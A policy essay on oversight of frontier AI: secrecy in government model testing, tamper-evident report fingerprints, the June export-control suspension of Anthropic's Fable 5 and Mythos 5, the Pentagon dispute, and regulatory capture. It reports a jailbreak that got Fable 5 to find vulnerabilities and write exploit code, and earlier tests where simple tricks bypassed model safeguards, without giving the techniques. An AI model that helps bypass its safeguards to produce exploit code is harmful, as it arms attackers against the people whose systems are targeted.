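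Testers also argue that they need secrecy to get access to models. Developers may give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. No developer would lend such a model to an institute that leaked. The argument clearly applies to the model itself and anything the developer reveals about how it works. But it can also be used to justify keeping almost anything secret, because a developer can always threaten to withdraw access if testers publish a bad result. AISI has to take such a threat seriously because it depends on developers' goodwill. The American government has less reason to, since it can put strong pressure on developers. If the law required developers to provide access, most of the argument would no longer apply.

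None of these arguments justifies hiding the criteria for long, and the withheld seven-page framework appears to consist mostly of criteria and procedures. A few lines might be sensitive, such as a description of where reviewers store the models, but the government could black those out and publish the rest.

### What outsiders could check

In its request, Protect Democracy raises the possibility of favouritism, citing a Wall Street Journal report that Trump takes a close interest in how much companies donate to his political causes. It gives no example of a donation that bought a developer better treatment, and none has come to light. But the secrecy makes it hard for honest officials to show that they have treated developers fairly.

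If two developers submitted models with similar scores, and officials cleared one after five days but held the other for 30, anyone with the scores and dates could ask why. Without them, outsiders would see only that one company launched earlier, and might assume its engineers were faster. To detect such favouritism, they would need the list of models, the results and the criteria, but not the test items. The criteria would also have to be precise enough to apply. If "state-of-the-art" has no clear definition, officials can use it to justify almost any decision, and publishing the phrase would not help much.

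The choice of trusted partners offers more obvious opportunities for corruption, because trusted status is worth money and officials grant it in private messages. A bank with early access can look for security flaws in its systems before criminals get the same model, and a security company can build a product before its rivals.

Publishing the method helps outsiders find errors, and testers do make consequential ones, as AISI's hacking tests in July showed. It also helps outsiders interpret scores. In the evaluation that included ARC-AGI-2, NIST disclosed that CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. NIST attributed this to differences in instructions, in the software around the model and in how much text the model may produce. Readers who know this will not mistake the lower score for a weaker model. If the NSA issued only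 a classified verdict, outsiders could not tell whether the model was weak or the test was unusual.

Outsiders who want to repeat a test need its tasks, or similar ones, as well as its method, and publishing the tasks conflicts directly with security. A journalist's declaration, which Protect Democracy (2026) filed in support of its lawsuit, cites an article by Jake Taylor, a former White House science official who wants the government to build public, standardised testing tools. He thinks the benefits of trusted, independent standards outweigh the risk that adversaries learn from them. His argument is convincing for most of the method but less so for live test items, because a public cyber test would soon end up in the training data of the models it is supposed to measure.

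Hickok compares the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where agencies publish criteria, invite comments and keep records that courts and independent experts can examine later. The comparison works well for criteria and decisions but less well for test items, because AI test items could contain information that helps someone attack a power station, while crash tests rarely carry that kind of risk.

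### Named and anonymous results

AISI has published some test results with the models' names and some without. In May 2024, in some of its earliest results, it identified five models from major developers only by colour. It found that simple tricks could get all five to ignore their safeguards, and that some gave harmful answers even without them. The results were a useful warning about the industry as a whole. But a hospital choosing between two of the models could not have used them to tell which was worse, and no developer had to answer for the findings.

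AISI and CAISI named Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in a later joint evaluation. NIST describes the evaluation as preliminary and based on a small set of public and private benchmarks. The published account includes the statistical uncertainty of the results and the fact that the testers switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. Moonshot can therefore dispute the comparison, and other testers can run Kimi K3 on the public benchmarks.

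AISI named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its report on the July incident, and two American models in the joint tests of 2024, so it does not name only foreign models. There is still some reason to suspect that it protects the companies that give it access, since it has less to lose by offending Moonshot. A fixed rule would remove that suspicion. AISI could, for example, name every model already on the market and keep only unreleased models anonymous.

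### Between secrecy and publication

The simplest compromise is to publish the results after a delay. In 2024 AISI and its American counterpart tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release and published reports within weeks of it. Security researchers do something similar with software flaws, often giving a company 90 days to repair one before they describe it in public. The publication date has to be fixed in advance, because if the tester can extend the delay whenever it likes, an embarrassing report may never appear.

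An agency can also publish an unclassified summary of classified work. Hickok notes that the order requires no such summary, even for Congress. A useful annual summary could state how many models developers submitted, how many the NSA Director designated as covered, how long the reviews took and how many partners got early access. None of this would help an attacker. But the agency writes about itself and may leave out whatever makes it look bad.

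Outside reviewers with security clearances could check the summary against the files. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, is an obvious candidate, but Hickok points out that the order gives it no role. Cleared reviewers could even read the test items and compare how officials had treated rival developers. Their independence would depend partly on who controls the clearances, because an administration that can withdraw them can remove an inconvenient reviewer. Reviewers should also be allowed to publish their conclusion, even if they must keep the reasons secret.

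Researchers can sometimes use a test without seeing it. NIST has announced a programme to give researchers a "sequestered testbed", a testing environment that its operators keep closed off. With such a design, a researcher could submit a model or a new testing method and get the scores back while the operator kept the tasks private. Outsiders could then repeat some of the work without putting the tasks into anyone's training data.

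None of these designs would necessarily reveal that somebody had changed a secret finding before reviewers saw it. Critics of the Commerce Department's testing centre already fear that it will soften or bury findings. A cryptographic fingerprint can expose changes to a finding. The fingerprint is a short string of characters, produced from a file of any length by a public procedure called a hash function. The same file always gives the same string, changing even a comma gives a completely different one, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches.

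When a tester's staff finish a report, *R*, they would generate a long random number, *r*, and calculate the fingerprint *h* = *H*(*r*, *R*), where *H* is the hash function. They would publish *h* at once and keep *r* and *R* secret. When the secrecy ends, or when a court or a cleared reviewer asks for the report, they would hand over both *r* and *R*. Anyone who has them can recalculate the fingerprint. If it differs from the published *h*, somebody has changed the report or handed over the wrong number.

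The random number prevents guessing. If the report contained only "covered" or "not covered", an outsider could calculate the fingerprint of each answer and see which one matched. Mixing in a long random number creates far too many combinations to try.

A fingerprint proves only that a document has not changed since a certain date, and the document may still be wrong. A dishonest tester could publish fingerprints of two different reports and later reveal the more convenient one, so each test should have a single numbered entry in a public register. Somebody also needs the legal power to demand the original, or the tester can keep it secret forever.

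Officials may also press staff to drop a test or make one harder before they finish the report. Testers can guard against some of this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the test plan and tasks before the model arrives. A reviewer could then compare the plan with the report and ask about any missing test, or check whether a company out of favour with the White House had faced a harder one.

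## Can a government misuse its power to suspend an AI model?

Review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary for American developers, but they must obey orders under export-control law, which restricts the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from two of Anthropic's models. In March the Pentagon had used procurement law to exclude Anthropic from defence work. Both times, officials cited national security, but some observers suspected they were punishing Anthropic for defying the government.

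### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. That model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

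Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of Amazon's report. Officials also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

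At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

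On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. Anthropic also promised the government early access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued earlier work, and Anthropic did not describe any of it as a condition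 for lifting the controls. According to Bove, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

### What officials have not explained

Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak was trivial. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the directive did almost nothing to limit hackers. But officials could reasonably have worried that if researchers had found a minor jailbreak within three days, someone else would soon find a more serious one. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

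The company had also promoted the idea that its models were dangerous, arguing that the first Mythos model was too risky to release broadly. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a company that keeps calling its product a munition will eventually meet a government that believes it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the fullest official account in testimony to a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns about the models with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own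 analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. No other department had reviewed the decision, and he said none had to.

Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards that the directive treated as inadequate. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and the White House has told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

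The government has not published the letter or its evaluation. It also has not said whether officials checked rival models for the same weakness, or exactly what persuaded them to lift the controls. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was treated as any other developer would have been.

### The law behind the letter

The government has not publicly named the statute it used. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's main authority over technology with both civilian and military uses. The Act lets the department send a company a private "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent these letters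 to American companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, and Kessler discussed the Anthropic letter as an "is informed" letter.

The government has a respectable case that export law covers AI models. Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always applied to software and other intangible technology. They can also apply inside the United States, because the law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export". That explains why the letter covered Anthropic's own employees.

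Earlier letters usually concerned particular customers, but this one covered all foreigners worldwide. Just Security calls its breadth unprecedented, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The letter also suits its apparent purpose poorly. The reported jailbreak concerned software flaws, so the department would have to explain how these relate to weapons of mass destruction or rely on another part of the export rules. A ban on foreigners is also an odd remedy for a jailbreak that works just as well for American criminals. Officials may simply have used the fastest tool they had, since Congress has given them no power designed for unsafe models.

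The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to consult the public on many rules, and it lets courts set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored the evidence. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's export decisions from both the consultation and this court review, so Anthropic could not have gone to court simply to argue that the letter was unreasonable. Courts have narrowed the Administrative Procedure Act's general exception for foreign affairs, according to Donohue (2026), but that is little help to a company when Congress has written a specific exemption.

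It could have argued that the department had exceeded its powers. In *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), Forecast International doubted that the directive would survive a challenge, partly because officials had invoked their authority ad hoc. But judges seldom accept such claims when Congress has closed off ordinary review.

Constitutional claims would also have remained available to Anthropic, which could have asked to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to reply. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit heard such a claim from Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the President had ordered to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site. The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's action, but the judges held that the government still had to show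 Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

A company could make two further arguments under the First Amendment. The first is that source code can be speech, which some judges accepted in 1990s cases about the export of encryption software. It is unclear how far this would help the provider of a service like Fable 5, which answers users' requests while its code stays private. The second is that the government may not retaliate against a company for its opinions, even with a power it could lawfully use for other reasons. But the company needs evidence of the motive, and a letter that gives no reasons provides very little. Anthropic negotiated, and no court ruled on the directive.

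### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

There was far more evidence of motive in the dispute with the Pentagon, because officials had explained their reasons on social media. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the dispute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but still refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to comply. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

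Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". The formal designation followed on 3 March.

Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Under the test she applied, a company must show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government must then prove that it would have done the same without the speech, not just that it could have. Lin found that the Pentagon had not proved this. The Pentagon relied entirely on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, who now also has a post in the Super Intelligence Force. Michael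 wrote it after the public announcements, and in it he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, after the designation was signed, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The memorandum also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot reach or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government dropped the point. Lin concluded that the company could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if anyone had asked it beforehand, and that the failure to ask violated due process. The claim of danger is also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months, although replacing software in military systems takes time.

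Lin's ruling covered only one of the two statutes under which the Pentagon had designated Anthropic. That statute is limited to sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation of a product by "any person". Anthropic had challenged its designation under that Act separately in the D.C. Circuit, where a panel upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation under the Act, and that the Act did not require a bad motive.

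The panel also disagreed with Lin about the Constitution. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. It also held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly telling the company its reasons and letting it contest them. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

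The two rulings partly concern different measures. The Pentagon may choose its suppliers, as Lin accepted, and a disagreement over contract terms is a good reason to choose another one. But such a disagreement hardly justifies forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic on projects unrelated to the military, and Lin's finding of retaliation is convincing for those wider bans. The panel's reading of "manipulate" is worrying because developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could apply the word to almost any developer.

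Lin permanently blocked the measures before her, but the other designation remains in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later the court had still not decided, and *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) suggested it would probably grant a rehearing.

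### How a safety power can hide a punishment

An official who wanted to hurt a developer through export controls could cite a real flaw in its model. Anthropic believes that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some jailbreak, so there would always be a flaw to cite. The official could also favour a developer by reading a similar report about its model and sending no letter. As long as the letters and evaluations stay secret, nobody outside government can compare the two decisions.

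The developer could expose the unfairness in court, but it has strong reasons not to sue. When the June letter arrived, Anthropic had just filed confidentially to go public, and its latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion. Investors would not welcome a long fight with a government that could suspend the company's best products. A lawsuit also would not have been much faster than negotiation. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic won a preliminary injunction 17 days after it sued, which was quick for a court, and the June suspension lasted only 18 days.

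Once a government has suspended one company's model, the threat of doing it again may be enough to make other companies comply. Executive Order 14409 sets out a path for developers that it describes as voluntary. But when a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer cooperate, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow that path, S&P Global reports.

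None of this proves that the June directive was a punishment. It is at least as likely that the government was honestly alarmed and handled the matter clumsily. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". The earlier quarrel with the Pentagon and Amodei's refusal to withdraw Fable 5 are grounds for suspicion, but Amazon's report was real, and the controls ended soon after Anthropic blocked the technique. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure.

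### Acting fast, with safeguards

The best argument for emergency powers is that some dangers require immediate action. Suppose testers discover that a simple prompt lets anyone use a public model to attack hospital networks. A public consultation would take months, and publishing the evidence would show more attackers how to do it. The developer might dispute the finding, since it would lose money every day the model was off the market. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that a statute sets out a fair and open process.

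This is a good argument for letting officials suspend a model before explaining why, but it does not justify keeping the order in force for weeks without an explanation. Three safeguards would limit such orders without delaying the initial suspension.

Officials should have to give the developer written reasons with the order or within a day. They should describe the evidence and explain why a narrower measure would not work. If other models have the same weakness, they should explain why those models can stay on sale. They could keep the dangerous details out of the public version. Officials presumably have their reasons before they shut down a product used by millions, so writing them down should not take long. But someone has to check the reasons. The statute in Lin's case already required Hegseth to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He did so,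 but nothing in the record showed which measures the Pentagon had considered.

The order should also expire quickly unless officials renew it on fresh written findings. Fourteen days would be a sensible period, since that is the usual limit for a temporary restraining order issued by an American federal court without hearing the other side. Under an order with no end date, the developer has to persuade officials to release its model, and it may offer them concessions unrelated to the reason for the order. Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak by building a new classifier, but it also promised computing power for government research, which did not address the jailbreak. The company may have made that promise gladly, but it is hard to be sure because it was negotiating with officials who controlled its product.

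Finally, a judge should be able to review the order within days, in private if the evidence is secret. Congress would have to amend the Export Control Reform Act to allow this. Judges know little about jailbreaks, but they would not have to decide how dangerous a model is in general. In June, a judge could have asked an independent tester whether weaker, publicly available models wrote the same exploit code. That test should take days at most. Fable 5 would still have gone offline on the Friday evening, but it might have been back the following week if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak.

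These safeguards would apply only to formal orders. Officials reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 before issuing any order, and the reported approach to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 was also a request. If Congress made orders harder to issue, officials would probably make more requests. Congress could require agencies to record each request and report it to a congressional committee, but officials could still avoid leaving a record by making requests over the phone.

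## Do AI developers capture the bodies that oversee them?

Governments can put pressure on developers, as the disputes over Anthropic showed, but developers can also influence the bodies that oversee them. People on almost every side of AI policy complain of "regulatory capture", though they disagree about who is capturing whom.

### Stigler's argument and a standard of proof

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of capture in 1971. Suppose a rule lets ten companies gain £10 million each but costs 50 million people £3 each. The public loses £150 million, which is more than the £100 million the companies gain. Yet each company has good reason to pay lobbyists to defend the rule, while hardly anyone will spend time fighting it to save £3. Stigler concluded that industries often get the regulation they want, including rules that keep out new competitors.

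According to *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), most commentators on AI still use "capture" in Stigler's sense. But researchers now also apply the word to companies that weaken rules or their enforcement. Here too, a developer that avoids an expensive safety test keeps all the savings, while the extra risk falls on everyone.

Stigler's argument gives a reason to expect capture but does not prove it in any particular case. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), set a stricter standard. Anyone who alleges capture should explain what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry caused the move. By this standard, neither a good rule that a developer lobbied for nor a bad rule that officials devised themselves counts as capture.

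### How developers gain influence

Lobbying is the easiest form of influence to count. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. That year, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by high-level members of the European Commission were with industry. Officials need to hear from companies, which know best what a rule would cost them. But if officials hear from few other people, they may mistake a trade association's view for a consensus.

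Developers can also influence overseers through careers. An official who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it, and one who used to work there may still share its views. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left for a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft later became the only company with two representatives at the senator's first AI forum, though that might be a coincidence. Overseers also need people who have built frontier models, and most of those people have worked for developers. The Trump administration reportedly treated such a background as disqualifying for CAISI's director, Collin Burns. A government that did this with every candidate would have few experts to choose from.

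Overseers also depend on developers for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise look for it in the dominant technology companies, which have an interest in the answer. A testing institute's staff may also soften a report without being asked, because they want permission to test the next model.

Capture through a shared outlook is the hardest kind to detect. One of Wei's interviewees reported that company executives who oppose regulation tell policymakers that "the builders" understand AI and are not afraid of it. An official who admires these executives may adopt their opinion without any lobbying. But agreement alone is poor evidence of capture. A tester at AISI and an engineer at a developer may worry about the same risk because they have seen the same test results.

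Finally, developers may benefit from rules that only large companies can afford. If a compulsory test cost £5 million, a developer that spends £1 billion on training a model could easily afford it, but a company with ten employees might have to close. Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small developers or less capable models.

### What two studies found

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts to find out which of these channels matter most in American AI policy. They conducted 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which were most relevant.

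Agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in nine. Most interviewees worried that industry would bring about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured, which matters when people cite the paper as proof of capture.

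Interviews suit this subject because much lobbying is private, and insiders can describe dinners and conversations that leave no public record. But the counts only cover how many interviews mentioned a channel of influence and do not measure how strongly it affects policy. Readers also cannot check the anonymous examples, and the choice of experts may have influenced the results. In early 2024 no authority in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts had little to say about how companies influence enforcement.

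Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hype about technology, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They picked 25 at random from a collection of articles they had discussed among themselves. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the EU's final negotiations on the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two researchers read each article separately and then settled their disagreements. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and 89 of the articles contained at least one.

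The numbers depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appears in 40% of the articles from their own collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. For the movement of people between government and industry, the figures are 24% and 5%. The researchers also had trouble identifying the mechanisms consistently. Before they conferred, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

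Many of the instances concern companies that broke or stretched copyright, privacy or competition law. This may be serious misconduct, but a company can break a law without influencing the people who enforce it. A news report that a company lobbied also doesn't show that it got what it wanted. The paper states that it does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, but it still urges policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Its data cannot support that conclusion, though other evidence might. The study is more useful as a checklist for investigators and as a record of arguments against regulation. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles.

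### The chair of ARIA

The British government faced a conflict of interest when Matt Clifford, chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), took a job at Anthropic and planned to keep his ARIA post. The job, made public on 2 September 2026, was to manage Anthropic's relations with governments outside North America. ARIA spends public money on high-risk science and does not oversee AI developers, but Clifford had also written the government's AI action plan and built the taskforce that became AISI.

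Two days later Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter to Narayan. She asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal from the affected decisions. ARIA was also a customer of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic said that Clifford had no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and no access to them.

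Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September. The same day Liam Byrne, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), asked the responsible department to publish its assessment and the advice behind it. He also complained that the department had not told his committee about the resignation.

The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), replied to Onwurah for the government on 18 September. Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and in August had agreed safeguards with him, including that he recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. After Clifford resigned, McDonald let him stay until 6 November under further conditions. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials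 to review how the department handles conflicts of interest.

McDonald described the safeguards fairly fully but did not explain the reasoning behind them. He covered the assessment in a few lines and did not say whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve. That was probably Onwurah's most important question, because a chair who is recused from a vote still has his inside knowledge. Clifford would have known what research ARIA planned to fund, and outsiders could not have checked whether this influenced his work for Anthropic. ARIA's conflicts policy relies on staff to manage their own conflicts in good faith. The ban on new partnerships was a better safeguard, since anyone with access to ARIA's contracts could check whether ARIA kept to it.

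Nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper, and no ARIA decision is known to have favoured Anthropic because of him, so the case falls far short of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. But conflict-of-interest rules exist so that the public does not have to wait for proof of capture. The department had approved his dual role in private, and the arrangement ended within five days of becoming public. In a similar complaint in June 2026, Transparency International EU and three other groups asked the European Commission to revoke the appointment of its new AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of Siemens (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission*).

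### Who is accused of capture?

Some investors and developers of open models accuse the leading companies of exaggerating AI's dangers to get governments to adopt rules that keep out competitors. This is possible. One of Wei's interviewees, a former congressional staffer, thought large companies might want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them little and force their competitors to catch up. But another interviewee doubted regulation would add much of a barrier when training a model can cost a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, partly for fear of capture, yet it finds that large technology companies have often exploited existing rules rather than sought new barriers to competition.

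Accusations of capture can also be self-interested. *Reverse regulatory capture*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes companies that complain of capture to prevent regulation. But an investor who would profit from weaker rules may still be right about a particular rule.

Others accuse donors who worry about catastrophic risks from AI of undue influence. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would shift attention from present dangers such as discrimination to speculative future ones. The concern is reasonable, because a donor who sincerely wants to help the public can still distort policy. But the fellowships show only that the foundation's money gave people access. To prove undue influence,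 critics would have to show that the fellows changed a policy for the worse, and the same standard would apply if a company had paid the fellows. Foundations also fund critics of the industry, including Birhane's laboratory.

The best-documented accusation is that companies mostly try to weaken rules. People interviewed by Wei and colleagues described attempts to widen the AI Act's exemption for open models and to raise the threshold of computing power above which stricter duties apply. Wei and colleagues also write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Birhane and colleagues cite an article claiming that successive drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, written with industry participation, weakened human rights protections until they became optional. A weaker rule can still be better if the original would have imposed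 large costs for little safety.

### Testing the accusation against Mistral

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which the AI Office now enforces, are a good case for applying Carpenter and Moss's standard. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the French developer Mistral. According to Wei and colleagues, he had been known as a critic of the technology industry but then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from requirements in the Act.

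The Act's stated purpose is one measure of the public interest. It is to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Mistral could argue that lighter rules would promote uptake by helping a European developer compete with American ones. A critic could reply that a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small French company makes it, so its developer should have the same duties. This reply is persuasive for the most capable models, but less so for weaker ones.

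Whether policy moved away from the public interest depends on which earlier version the final Act is compared with. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on all developers of general-purpose models. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. The final Act kept binding duties but reserved the strictest for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and it exempted many open models from some duties. Compared with the Parliament's version, this was a partial move towards what Mistral wanted. But the final Act was stricter than the Commission's original 2021 proposal, which had no special rules for general-purpose models.

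The hardest claim to prove is that Mistral caused the change. The company clearly had a motive, and its adviser lobbied for an exemption. But the French government had its own reasons to want a strong domestic AI industry, and larger companies were also lobbying for weaker rules. Better evidence would be a Mistral draft whose wording reappeared in a French proposal, or records showing that officials changed their minds after meeting O. Neither study offers evidence of this kind. The available evidence shows that Mistral tried to weaken the rules and ended up with some of what it wanted, but it doesn't prove capture.

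Such proof is easier to find when companies' comments on a draft rule have to be public. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee made this kind of comparison in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), using almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 American rules. They found that only business commenters influenced the final rules. Researchers could repeat this for AI rules, though they would still have to argue separately that the changes harmed the public.

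### Remedies

A cooling-off period makes officials wait before they take a job with a company they dealt with in government, or before they lobby former colleagues. There is some evidence that officials favour companies that might hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But their study does not show that a waiting period would have changed the examiners' behaviour.

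Rules on the jobs former officials take probably do little if there is no penalty for breaking them. When Lord Booth-Smith, a former Downing Street chief of staff, went to work for Anthropic, the official advisory committee warned in *Advice Letter Liam Booth-Smith External Affairs Anthropic PBC* that his contacts could give the company an unfair advantage. In a case unrelated to AI, the committee's interim head, Isabel Doverty, complained in *Letter to Cabinet Office RH Stephenson Harwood Regal Holdco* that the system relied entirely on applicants' cooperation because it had no sanctions. In July 2025 the government announced that it would close the committee and enforce the rules more strictly, according to a summary of the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Letter from Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster on Propriety and ethics* (2025).

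Engineers may refuse to join a testing institute such as AISI if a waiting period bars them from returning to industry for two years. A better rule for most staff might combine a short wait with bans on owning shares in developers and on testing a recent employer's models. The head of an overseer should never work for a developer at the same time. Almost everything the head does could affect that developer or its rivals, so recusal would leave the head with too little to do.

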